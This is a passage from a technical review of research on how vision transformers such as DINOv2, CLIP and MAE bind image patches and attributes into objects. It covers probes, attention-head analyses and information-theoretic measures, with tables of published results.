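where $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that along one direction every patch of a mug has the value 1 and every patch of a plate has the value −1. Two mug patches then add up to 2, two plate patches to −2, and a mixed pair to 0. No cutoff can put 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the values solves the problem, because the product is 1 for both same-object pairs and −1 for the mixed pair. The quadratic probe adds up such products over many directions:

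$$\sigma(x^\top W y+b),\qquad W=W_1^\top W_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ project the tokens into a smaller space, where the probe compares them. $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the two patches makes no difference.

An attention head compares tokens in the same way as the quadratic probe. Apart from normalisation and scaling, its score for a pair is $q_i\cdot k_j=x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$, which is the probe's formula with $W_Q^\top W_K$ in place of $W$. If the probe can decode IsSameObject at one layer, a head in the next layer could probably compute something similar and use it to choose which tokens to average.

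Li and colleagues compared this probe with several others. A diagonal version multiplies each entry of $x$ only by the corresponding entry of $y$. Two "pointwise" probes classify each patch separately, giving probabilities $p$ and $q$, and use $p\cdot q$ as the score. One classifies patches by object class, so it cannot tell two dogs apart. The other assigns each patch to one of ten numbered objects in the image.

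The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers on. Its lead over the class probe suggests that the tokens distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object. Its lead over the diagonal probe is less surprising, since single entries of the residual stream have no special status. The numbered-object probe scored lower, perhaps partly because it had the harder task of assigning numbers by one fixed rule across all images.

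### Results by model

Most random pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. The table gives the best quadratic probe for each model. The last column is the gain in accuracy over this baseline, divided by the 27.4 percent of pairs that the baseline gets wrong.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer | Baseline errors removed |
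|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 | 59% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 | 14% |

In DINOv2-Large, the signal that two patches belong to the same object appears in the middle layers and peaks at layer 18. The peak layers for the supervised model and CLIP are less informative, because their accuracy hardly changes from layer to layer. MAE's best score is lower than the 77.16 percent that Li and colleagues obtained by applying a single cutoff to the distance between two patch embeddings.

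They conclude that networks acquire binding through particular training tasks, since the networks' architectures are nearly the same. They suggest that DINO learns binding because matching different crops of an image rewards features that stay with an object, and that CLIP learns it because a phrase such as "the red car" leads it to group the car's patches. They did not test either explanation.

The comparison also puts some models at a disadvantage. To give every model the same patch grid, Li's group enlarged the images and, for models with a smaller input size such as CLIP, cut them into several crops. Patches in different crops cannot attend to each other, so the network cannot relate them. DINOv2 processed each image whole, which may account for some of its lead.

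### Three red cars and a red boat

Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat, and mapped the probe's scores at successive layers of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red bodywork and red hull. In middle layers, it mostly grouped patches of the same object. Towards the output, it grouped patches by class, increasingly grouping all the red cars together.

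In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, the scores for pairs with one patch on each car correctly cluster near 0 before layer 12. They rise through the later layers, and many are close to 1 by the last layer.

Li's group attribute this to the loss of position information. Two identical patches produce identical queries, keys and values unless their position embeddings differ, so a network can only distinguish identical cars by their positions. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates did become much less accurate, but only at layer 21, well after the cars' representations had begun to merge. Something else therefore seems to start the merging, though the loss of position information may complete it.

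In another test, they used four copies of one car. They subtracted the token for each patch of the first car from the token for the matching patch of each other car, and the differences formed three separate clusters, one per car. They take this as evidence that a small part of each token identifies the object. But the copies differ only in position, so the clusters might equally reflect position, and the method counts any positional difference as part of the binding signal.

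### Testing whether the network uses the signal

If attention relies on IsSameObject, patches should attend more to patches of their own object. Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights in the next, using the image of two cars and a boat. In middle layers the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in attention. They had expected a modest correlation, because attention has many other functions. In deep layers, some background patches received strong attention despite low IsSameObject scores.

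They also intervened at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. The probe's matrix gives each token a binding component, $b_i=x_i^\top W$. In one experiment they shuffled these components among the patches of an image. In the other they used the true object outlines to move each component towards the average for its object:

$$\tilde b_i=(1-\alpha)\,\bar b_{\text{object}}+\alpha\,b_i$$

They then retrained simple classifiers on the network's output to label each region by class (semantic segmentation) or to separate individual objects (instance segmentation). The scores are the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

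| Change to the binding component | Classes | Individual objects | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to object average ($\alpha=0.5$) | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by object average ($\alpha=0$) | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by a fifth and the score for classes by a ninth, as expected if the component mainly distinguishes objects. The rise in DINO's loss suggests that the component also helps with the task the network was trained for.

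The component may also contain other information, such as position or texture, which shuffling would scramble along with the binding signal. Shuffling another component of equal size would show how much of the damage is specific to binding. Injecting the object average uses the true outlines and so supplies part of the answer, yet it raised the score for individual objects by less than two points. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

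### Binding weakens with distance

Two random patches of one object are usually close together. A probe could therefore score well by joining neighbours, even if the network did not represent objects as wholes. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, tested this by measuring how often a probe joins two patches of the same object at different distances. The models were DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large. The probability falls with distance $d$, measured in patches, and then levels off:

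$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

Here $c$ is the value the probability approaches at long distances, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the distance term decays. For DINOv3 on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the fit gave $\lambda\approx5.5$ and $c\approx0.43$. The distance term falls to 37 percent of its starting value ($e^{-1}$) at 5.5 patches and to 14 percent ($e^{-2}$) at 11. Setting $a$ to 0.34 roughly reproduces the measured probability of 0.69 for the nearest pairs. The formula then gives 0.56 at 5.5 patches and 0.48 at 11, and Singal measured 0.44 beyond 15.

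The decay hardly depends on the size of the object. On ADE20K, for pairs 10 to 15 patches apart, DINOv3's probability was between 0.54 and 0.59 in every size group from 8–16 patches to more than 64. The smallest of these objects must be thin, like a pole, or in separate pieces, though, since an object of 16 patches could not otherwise span that distance.

All three types of probe showed the decay, though its size varied, and Singal concludes that the decay is a property of the representation. In DINOv3, the fall from pairs less than 4 patches apart to pairs more than 15 apart was 0.19 with a quadratic probe and 0.44 with a small neural network. CLIP showed a similar decay, with $\lambda\approx7.6$. In MAE, the signal was too close to chance to show a decay.

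The probes could have learned to use distance itself, since near pairs in the training data are mostly on one object and far pairs mostly on two. Patch position is readable from DINOv2's tokens, and a quadratic probe can multiply two positions to get a rough measure of nearness. It would then give distant pairs lower scores even if the network represented both ends of a bus equally well as parts of that bus. Using several probes doesn't rule this out, because all three were trained on the same kind of pairs. The floor probability of 0.43 for distant patches on one object is evidence of binding only if equally distant patches on different objects score lower.

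### Tests that hold distance constant

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes nearness as a shortcut. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs across two objects of the same category in the same image, matching them exactly for distance and direction. For example, for a pair of patches on one zebra that are three rows and one column apart, the comparison includes a pair with the same offset across two zebras. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Nearness alone scored 0.79 on COCO without matching and 0.5 with it.

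Under these conditions, simple similarity between tokens in the residual stream scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight ViT-B models, while comparisons of queries and keys inside the best attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81. Much of the apparent object binding in token similarity therefore comes from distance and category. But queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so the stream must contain more information about individual objects than token similarity reveals.

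The study also recorded where these heads read from. It averages the positions $p_j$ of all patches, weighted by the attention that patch $i$ pays them:

$$\mu_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

The weights here exclude tokens with no position in the image and sum to one. Patches on the same object tend to have similar values of $\mu_i$, which the study calls their attention address. In one DINOv2 head, addresses could be used to tell whether two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person, with an AUC of 0.935. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, also find object information in comparisons between patches. They argue that the [CLS] attention map, where Caron and colleagues saw object outlines, dilutes this information.

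People, too, find distant parts of an object harder to connect. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. They matched the distances between the dots across same-object and different-object trials. The students were right 90 percent of the time. They answered more slowly when two dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

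Adeli's team then trained a small network to tell from two patch tokens in a model's last layer whether the patches belong to the same object. The network was right on 91.9 percent of trials with DINOv3 and 89.0 percent with DINOv2. Distance can't explain these scores, although category may help, since the two objects could be of different kinds. A model can therefore group patches well overall and still show a decay with distance, and some of that decay may reflect how hard it is to tell from a photograph that two distant surfaces belong together.

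### Large objects, neighbours of the same class, parts and occlusion

Singal used the decay to predict where grouping should fail, most plainly in large objects, which contain more distant pairs of patches. The share of same-object pairs that the probe joined fell from 97.5 percent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 percent for objects of more than 64. A network that behaves like this probe would tend to split a bus into pieces but keep a faraway pedestrian whole.

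The probe also wrongly joined separate objects, more often when they were of the same class. At the layer where this effect was strongest, it correctly separated same-class pairs 13.5 percentage points less often than different-class pairs in DINOv2, and 12.5 points less often in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching them for object size, so neither explains the gap. A simple similarity cutoff gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points.

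On COCO the gap was 10.5 points with size matched, and 27.8 points for objects of fewer than 24 patches. Singal interprets the floor $c$ as the part of the signal that depends on class, meaning that patches beyond a certain distance stay joined because they belong to the same class. A simpler possible explanation for the trained probe's larger gap is that most different-object pairs in its training data were probably of different classes, which would train it to treat a shared class as evidence of a shared object.

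ADE20K also labels parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The probe joined a patch on the handle to a patch elsewhere on the mug as often as it joined any two patches on the mug. This is correct for most purposes, but it means the probe cannot show whether the network also represents the handle as a separate unit.

Partly hidden objects at first appeared easier to bind than unhidden ones, by 8 to 10 points. When Singal compared objects of the same size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. On average, then, the networks were no more likely to treat a partly hidden object as several objects than an unhidden one, even though something in front of an object often splits it into separate regions. A harder test would use only pairs of patches on opposite sides of the obstacle, since many pairs on a partly hidden object lie on the same side.

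### Does class confusion grow towards the output?

The two studies of DINOv2 seem to disagree about the late layers. In the image with the red cars, grouping by class became stronger towards the output, but in Singal's data the same-class gap was largest halfway through the network and small at the end.

| Relative depth | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-class gap, DINOv2 (points) | 6.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
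| Same-class gap, DINOv3 (points) | 12.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Li and colleagues looked at the scores themselves, for pairs of patches on two cars, whereas Singal subtracted one error rate from another. Suppose the probe wrongly joins 10 percent of different-class pairs and 23.5 percent of same-class pairs at mid-depth, and 30 and 34 percent at the output. The gap has shrunk from 13.5 to 4 points, but the probe now wrongly joins more same-class pairs. Checking whether this happened would require both error rates at each layer.

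The samples also differ. The car test uses a few made-up images, some with exact copies of a car that differ only in position. ADE20K has thousands of scenes, and two chairs in a scene usually differ in angle, lighting or colour. A late layer may distinguish such chairs even if it merges identical cars. Singal tested only four layers per model and describes the results on depth as preliminary.

Evidence from attention heads supports part of each account. *Objects as Addresses* placed identical copies of a zebra on one background. At layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2, the patches of each copy had their own attention address, and when one copy moved, its address moved with it while the other copy's address barely changed. The network therefore still has information that separates identical objects in its late layers. But in the last layer, grouping patches by the similarity of their features tended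 to merge objects of the same category. This method scored 0.289, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.615 for grouping by part of an attention head's queries.

In the late layers, separate cars are probably hard to tell apart by the overall similarity of their output tokens, and many systems compare tokens this way. The network is less likely to have lost the distinction between the cars. A probe trained on all kinds of objects may fail to detect it because class is an easier cue.

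### Following a continuous outline

These studies show that patches of an object are often linked, but not which visual cues link them. Early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists described several cues that people use, including similarity, proximity and continuity (the tendency to see elements along a smooth line as one thing). In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested continuity in seven 12-layer ViTs.

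Tartaglini and Lepori used images of two identical blobs of one colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart, on a plain background. Similarity doesn't help show which patches belong together in these images, and nearness often doesn't either. They trained a quadratic probe on intact images to decide whether two patches were on the same blob, and also tested it on two scrambled versions with broken outlines. One version rotated each object patch in place, and the other shuffled the patches among the positions the objects occupied. They repeated the experiment with thin open curves. The table gives the best layer's accuracy, with scrambled results taken from the easier of the two versions. Guessing would be about 50 percent accurate.

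| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| CLIP B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

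Breaking the outline lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves. Accuracy on the scrambled images was still far above guessing, so the models evidently use other cues too. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on scrambled images.

To find the mechanism, Tartaglini and Lepori measured how strongly each attention head links neighbouring patches along an outline. They divided the head's attention to a patch that continues the outline by its attention to the same patch after rotation. A ratio of 8 means the head attends eight times as strongly when the outline continues. Heads with high ratios were mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same heads had high ratios for blobs, curves and ImageNet photographs. In untrained networks, no head beyond the first layer responded to continuity.

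Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads before a given layer with their averages. In every model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones at one or more layers. Because they report the layer with the most selective effect, chance alone would produce some positive results. For at least one layer per model, the heads were usually more selective than random sets of heads. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but somewhat preliminary. They measured only the probe's accuracy, so the heads' effect on the network's own output remains unknown.

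### The conflicting results for MAE

MAE scored highest on blobs, although it was the weakest model in the photograph studies by Li's group and Singal. Its training task may explain the high score, because continuing the lines that enter a hidden patch from its neighbours helps the model fill in that patch. An earlier study, *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), found heads in MAE that separate a figure from its background and group elements by continuity and proximity.

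In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the pixels that MAE fills in. They hid one segment of a dashed outline, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five more distant segments. The reconstruction changed, in several cases becoming fainter or more diffuse, so MAE uses more of the outline than the part next to the gap. They also continued training one copy of the model on ordinary photographs and another on versions in which the objects' overall structure had been destroyed. Both copies then had to complete shapes whose edges are only implied by notched discs at the corners. The score for matching the correct edges was 0.516 after training on photographs and 0.263 after training on the disrupted images.

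A blob has one colour and one outline, so following the outline is enough to find the whole object. A person in a photograph has a face, a striped shirt and dark trousers, with strong edges between them, so grouping by continuity can separate parts that belong together. That would explain why a model that follows outlines well groups patches in photographs poorly.

It can't be the full explanation, because MAE did fairly well on photographs in the two-dot task. Adeli and colleagues got 80.7 percent from MAE's last layer, compared with 72.2 and 70.6 percent for two supervised ViTs, while Li and colleagues found that the supervised model did much better than MAE. The supervised models were trained with different recipes, and Adeli's team used only last layers, where a classifier's grouping may be weaker than in earlier layers. They also used a small neural network as the readout, which can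 find relations that a quadratic probe misses. Testing the same MAE and supervised models on uncropped photographs at every layer, with both readouts and with distances matched, would show which of these differences reverses the order.

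## Probes for which attributes belong to the same object

A ViT could group every patch of an image correctly and still not give a classifier the information to identify the circle as the blue object, since IsSameObject doesn't depend on an object's colour or shape. A tiny object that fits inside one patch needs no grouping, but the network can still lose its colour by averaging that patch with others. Li and colleagues left forms of binding beyond patches for later work. Huang and colleagues, whose team includes Li, treat the binding of attributes as an amount of information that a token contains.

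### Binding information

Huang's team describes a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ records which attributes occur anywhere in the scene. The object code $O$ records which objects occur, each defined by its combination of attributes. If two objects shared both colour and shape, separating them would require another attribute, such as location.

Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability.

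| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ (red, blue, square, circle) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| $O$ (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Sum of attribute vectors | $r+b+s+c$ | $r+b+s+c$ |
| One vector per object | $r+s$ and $b+c$ | $b+s$ and $r+c$ |

The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ in bits. Here it is 1, because one yes-or-no answer settles which scene it is. If $Z$ is the network's representation of the picture, $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$. Binding information is the difference:

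$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

The additive code is the same for both scenes, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and $I(O;Z)=1-1=0$. With one vector per object, no uncertainty remains and $I(O;Z)=1$. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues also designed a test set of such image pairs, which have the same attributes in different combinations.

Now add two more scenes, a red square with a green circle and a green square with a red circle, and let all four be equally likely. $H(O)$ is then 2 bits. The additive code shows whether the second colour is blue or green, which is worth 1 bit, so it appears to contain half of the binding information. But it still doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. A second measure therefore subtracts what $Z$ reveals about the attributes alone:

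$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction works because anyone who knows the objects also knows the attributes. For the additive code it gives $1-1=0$, as it should.

### From a probe's loss to a number of bits

Nobody can compute $H(O\mid Z)$ directly for a real network, so Huang's team estimates it with probes. A probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigned to the correct one. In the example with two scenes, a probe that always assigns the correct scene probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the representation must contain at least 0.85 of the 1 bit. A better probe might find more, so $H(O)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information.

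When a scene can contain many possible objects, $O$ has too many values for a single probe to rank, so Huang and colleagues train one probe per possible object and add up the losses. Each probe receives the representation and the true answers for all earlier objects on the list, because the objects are not independent. For example, if every picture contains 18 objects and the first 50 answers already include all 18, the remaining objects must be absent. Without the earlier answers, the total loss of one set of probes rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

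Estimating $I(O;Z\mid F)$ also requires probes for the attributes. The estimate is not a lower bound, because a poor attribute probe underestimates $I(F;Z)$, and subtracting too small a value makes the estimate too large.

### Eighteen coloured shapes

Huang's team generated a dataset called ColorShape, in which 8 colours and 8 shapes give 64 possible objects. For each image they chose 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared at least once. They placed the 18 objects at random without overlap. No set of colours and shapes appeared in both the training and test images, so a probe could not succeed by memorising such sets.

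For a given choice of 6 colours and 6 shapes, there are 8,058,525,440 valid ways to pick the 18 objects, which is 32.9 bits. The test images used 131 choices of colours and shapes, which adds 7.0 bits and gives $H(O)=39.9$. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which colours are paired with which shapes.

The model was DINOv2-Large. The probes on its final [CLS] token were of three kinds: linear, quadratic, and a neural network with four hidden layers. The probes on the final patch tokens used a simple form of attention. Each object's probe learned a query, scored every patch token against it, and applied a quadratic probe to the weighted average of the tokens. All figures are for the test images.

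| Tokens and probe | Loss for objects (bits) | $I(O;Z)$ (bits) | Share of 39.9 bits | $I(O;Z\mid F)$ (bits) | Share of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| [CLS], quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| [CLS], neural network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Patch tokens, attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The percentages follow from the losses, apart from rounding:

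$$\frac{39.9-20.6}{39.9}\approx 48\%,\qquad \frac{39.9-3.1}{39.9}\approx 92\%$$

For the second measure, the attribute probes had losses of 1.6 bits on [CLS] and 1.2 bits on the patch tokens. The [CLS] token therefore holds $7.0-1.6=5.4$ bits of information about the attributes, and subtracting this from 19.4 leaves roughly 14 bits about the pairings.

Probes can predict which colours and shapes are present almost as well from [CLS] as from the patch tokens, with best losses of 1.3 and 1.2 bits respectively. The two differ almost entirely in how well probes can predict which colour goes with which shape, as one would expect if averaging had mixed the objects together.

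The [CLS] token is not purely additive, however, because it still contains at least some of the pairings. They are in a form that a linear probe can hardly read. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier reports of CLIP behaving like an unordered bag of attributes relied mainly on linear probes. They also tried a quadratic probe that reuses its weights, so that "red square" and "red circle" share everything to do with red:

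$$\text{score(red square)}=(U_{\text{red}}\,x)\cdot(V_{\text{square}}\,x)+b$$

With a sixth of the parameters, the loss rose only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. For example, a [CLS] token that recorded roughly where each colour and each shape occurs would work this way. The dot product would then be large when red and square occur in the same place. The experiment doesn't show whether DINOv2 uses location like this.

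Huang's team concludes that [CLS] encodes less than half of the binding information, but this result depends on the choice of test images. Over all 784 possible sets of colours and shapes, $H(O)$ would be 42.5 bits, and the same loss of 20.6 bits would mean that [CLS] encodes about 52 percent. The gap between [CLS] and the patch tokens is far too large for the choice of images to matter.

The patch tokens' high score is also less surprising because the objects in ColorShape never overlap. Most patches show at most one object, so the tokens start out with the objects separated. The probe used this separation, as the probe's highest attention weight almost always fell on a patch of the object when that object was present. The result shows that DINOv2's 24 layers preserve the separation in scenes where this is easy to do.

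### More attributes and real photographs

To compare datasets, Huang and colleagues used a different representation, [CLS] joined to the plain average of the final patch tokens, and a different measure, the share of $I(O;Z\mid F)$. The results of this comparison therefore describe pooled vectors and are not directly comparable with the 48.5 and 92.2 percent above.

One experiment tested CLIP on ColorShape images with 1 to 7 colours and 1 to 7 shapes. As both numbers grew, the number of possible ways to pair colours with shapes in an image rose from 1 to about $2^{43}$, and the probes decoded a smaller share of the information about the pairings. With 7 colours and 7 shapes, they still decoded 47.7 percent, or about 20 bits. That is more than the total for 4 colours and 4 shapes, where there are only 16 possible objects and so at most 16 bits. CLIP's pooled vector thus contained more information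 about the pairings in the harder scenes, but the total to be decoded grew faster. The number of objects per image also grew, up to 24, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more colours and shapes from the effect of more objects.

The table compares three encoders on ColorShape (with 7 colours and 7 shapes), CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple solids) and two selections from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. One selection uses only colours, and the other uses the 20 most common attributes of any kind.

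| Encoder | ColorShape | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

Results on photographs were about as good as on ColorShape. The percentages for photographs are less reliable than the others, because nobody knows the true entropy of the pairings in photographs. Huang's team estimated it by assuming that objects occur independently of one another, but a photograph with green grass is more likely than most to contain a blue sky.

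Higher resolution helped CLIP most on ColorShape, where it gained 8.7 points, compared with less than a point on CLEVR and on colours in photographs. The extra patches seem to help mainly when a picture contains many small objects.

### Occlusion

CLEVR scenes can be used to test the effect of occlusion, because lowering the camera makes near objects hide far ones. Huang and colleagues rendered scenes with 4 colours and 3 shapes from five camera heights and probed DINOv2-Large. At the lowest height, the pooled vector contained 45.0 percent of the pairing information (5.8 bits). The share rose to 51.1, 53.3, 55.4 and 58.7 percent (7.6 bits) as the camera was raised.

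By contrast, Singal found almost no effect of occlusion on patch grouping in the same model once object size was matched. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose a red cube hides all but a thin strip of a grey cube. A patch probe can still correctly group the patches on the strip. But the strip may not show that the grey object is a cube, so the pairing "grey cube" is uncertain even though every visible patch is in the right group. A completely hidden object contributes no pairs of patches, so it cannot lower the grouping score, but the CLEVR test still counts it as an object that the probe should have found.

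Pooling adds to the difference because a strip that covers 3 of 256 patches makes up just over 1 percent of the average token, however well those 3 tokens represent it. Singal's probe compared individual patch tokens, and matching objects by size probably removed much of the effect of having fewer visible patches.

In the CLEVR experiment, some of the missing information may never have been in the image, so the result doesn't show that occlusion makes the network attach attributes to the wrong objects. Leaving out scenes with completely hidden objects and applying the attention probe to the patch tokens at each camera height would help to find the cause. If the probe could still recover the attribute pairings from the patch tokens at the lowest camera height, most of the loss would come from pooling.

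### Selecting a place before averaging

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, August 2026) tests how much a probe's results depend on how it reads the tokens. It compares several ways of turning a frozen encoder's final patch tokens into one vector. The main model is SigLIP, which has 729 patch tokens, and the paper repeats the tests with CLIP and SigLIP 2.

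Their "foveated" readout, named after the small area of sharp vision in the human eye, has a single query vector $q$. It scores each patch token $x_i$ and takes a weighted average:

$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\cdot q/T)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\cdot q/T)}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. A small classifier then predicts the answer from $z$. Training adjusts the query and the classifier using only the correct answers, without any information about where the target is.

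They used three tasks:

- Colour and shape. Each image contains one target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the classifier has to name the combination. Some of the other objects share the target's colour and others share its shape, but none has a target colour together with a target shape.
- Shape alone. All objects are black, and the classifier has to say whether the image contains a small circle or a small triangle. The other objects are up to 11.5 times as large.
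- Colour in photographs. Two questions about one photograph ask for the colours of two objects of the same category, such as the upper and the lower of two animals. The query comes from the question, by way of a frozen text encoder.

The classifier gets credit for a pair only if both of its answers are correct. In the two artificial tasks, a pair is an image and an edited version with a different answer. In the photograph task, a pair is two questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs with two correct answers for SigLIP.

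| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape alone | Colour in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |
| Question without the image | – | – | 2.3 |
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Average of all patch tokens | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Foveated readout | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Readout given the target's location | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |

CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern. On the colour and shape task, the summary vector and plain average scored at most 8.7 percent across all three encoders, while the foveated readout scored at least 93.5 percent. When the target was alone in the image, SigLIP 2's summary vector and average classified it almost perfectly, so clutter causes the failure.

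Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. If an edit changes $M$ of the $N$ patch tokens by an average of $\Delta$, the average of all tokens changes by only $(M/N)\,\Delta$. When 6 of 729 tokens change, this is 0.8 percent of $\Delta$, and every other object in the image also affects the average. A readout that puts 90 percent of its weight on those 6 tokens changes by about $0.9\,\Delta$.

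Dilution is only part of the explanation for the colour and shape task, because their edits there swap attributes between two objects. If a red circle is the target and there is a purple star elsewhere, the edited image has a purple circle and a red star. The tokens on the star change as well, in the opposite direction. In a purely additive code, the two changes cancel exactly:

$$(r+\text{circle})+(p+\text{star})=(p+\text{circle})+(r+\text{star})$$

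This is the same ambiguity as in the two scenes in the first table, but in an image with dozens of objects. In the task with black shapes, the edit changes only the target, so nothing cancels, and the summary vector and the average do much better than guessing. Cancellation would explain the difference in results, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

The classifiers on pooled vectors also seem to have learned a shortcut. On unedited images with 10 to 19 other objects, the classifier that used the average token was right 65.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points for the same increase in decoys with the other target shape. It apparently relied on counts of colours and shapes across the whole image. Swapping attributes leaves these counts unchanged, so the classifier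 gives the same answer as before, which is wrong for the edited image. The foveated readout's accuracy stayed between 97.2 and 98.6 percent regardless of the decoys.

A score near guessing therefore doesn't prove that a pooled vector contains no pairings. When counting often works on the training images, training does little to make a classifier use subtler information. Huang's probes, which had to identify every object in the image and were trained on more than six times as many images, did find pairings in the [CLS] token of DINOv2.

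The foveated readout can succeed without a feature for "red circle" if the target's colour and shape are in the same token. A query that adds one point for the target colour and one for the target shape gives the target 2 points and each decoy at most 1.

In photographs, the foveated readout did about four times as well as the pooled vectors, but it was still wrong on at least one of the two questions in 83 percent of pairs. It put most of its weight on about 5 of the 729 patches. Some of the errors come from the data, since many objects have more than one colour and the human labels are noisy. The 33.0 percent score for a known location is a doubtful upper bound, because the paper describes that readout in two ways. According to the main text, it averages the frozen tokens inside the target's box, but according to the appendix, the encoder received an enlarged crop of the target. With a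 crop, the encoder gets more detail and no competing objects, so the score would not measure what the original tokens contained.

### Secondary objects and the [CLS] token

Evidence that [CLS] neglects part of the scene predates these studies. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to name objects in COCO photographs. Each photograph contained a primary object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair, bench, couch or bed. They balanced the combinations so that the animal did not predict the furniture.

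In BLIP, an encoder trained partly to caption images, a probe on the [CLS] token identified the primary object with 0.91 accuracy, compared with 0.92 for a probe on the average of that object's patch tokens. For the secondary object, the accuracies were 0.66 and 0.81. Most other encoders showed a similar gap. The exception was the large CLIP model, where the [CLS] token gave higher accuracy than the objects' patch tokens.

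These probes tested for categories, not attributes, so they can't show whether [CLS] would attach the dog's colour to the couch. But they show that a summary vector can lose an object, which would also lower Huang's measure. That measure counts both a missing blue circle and a blue circle mistaken for a red one as lost binding information, although only the second is an illusory conjunction.

### Where the information is lost

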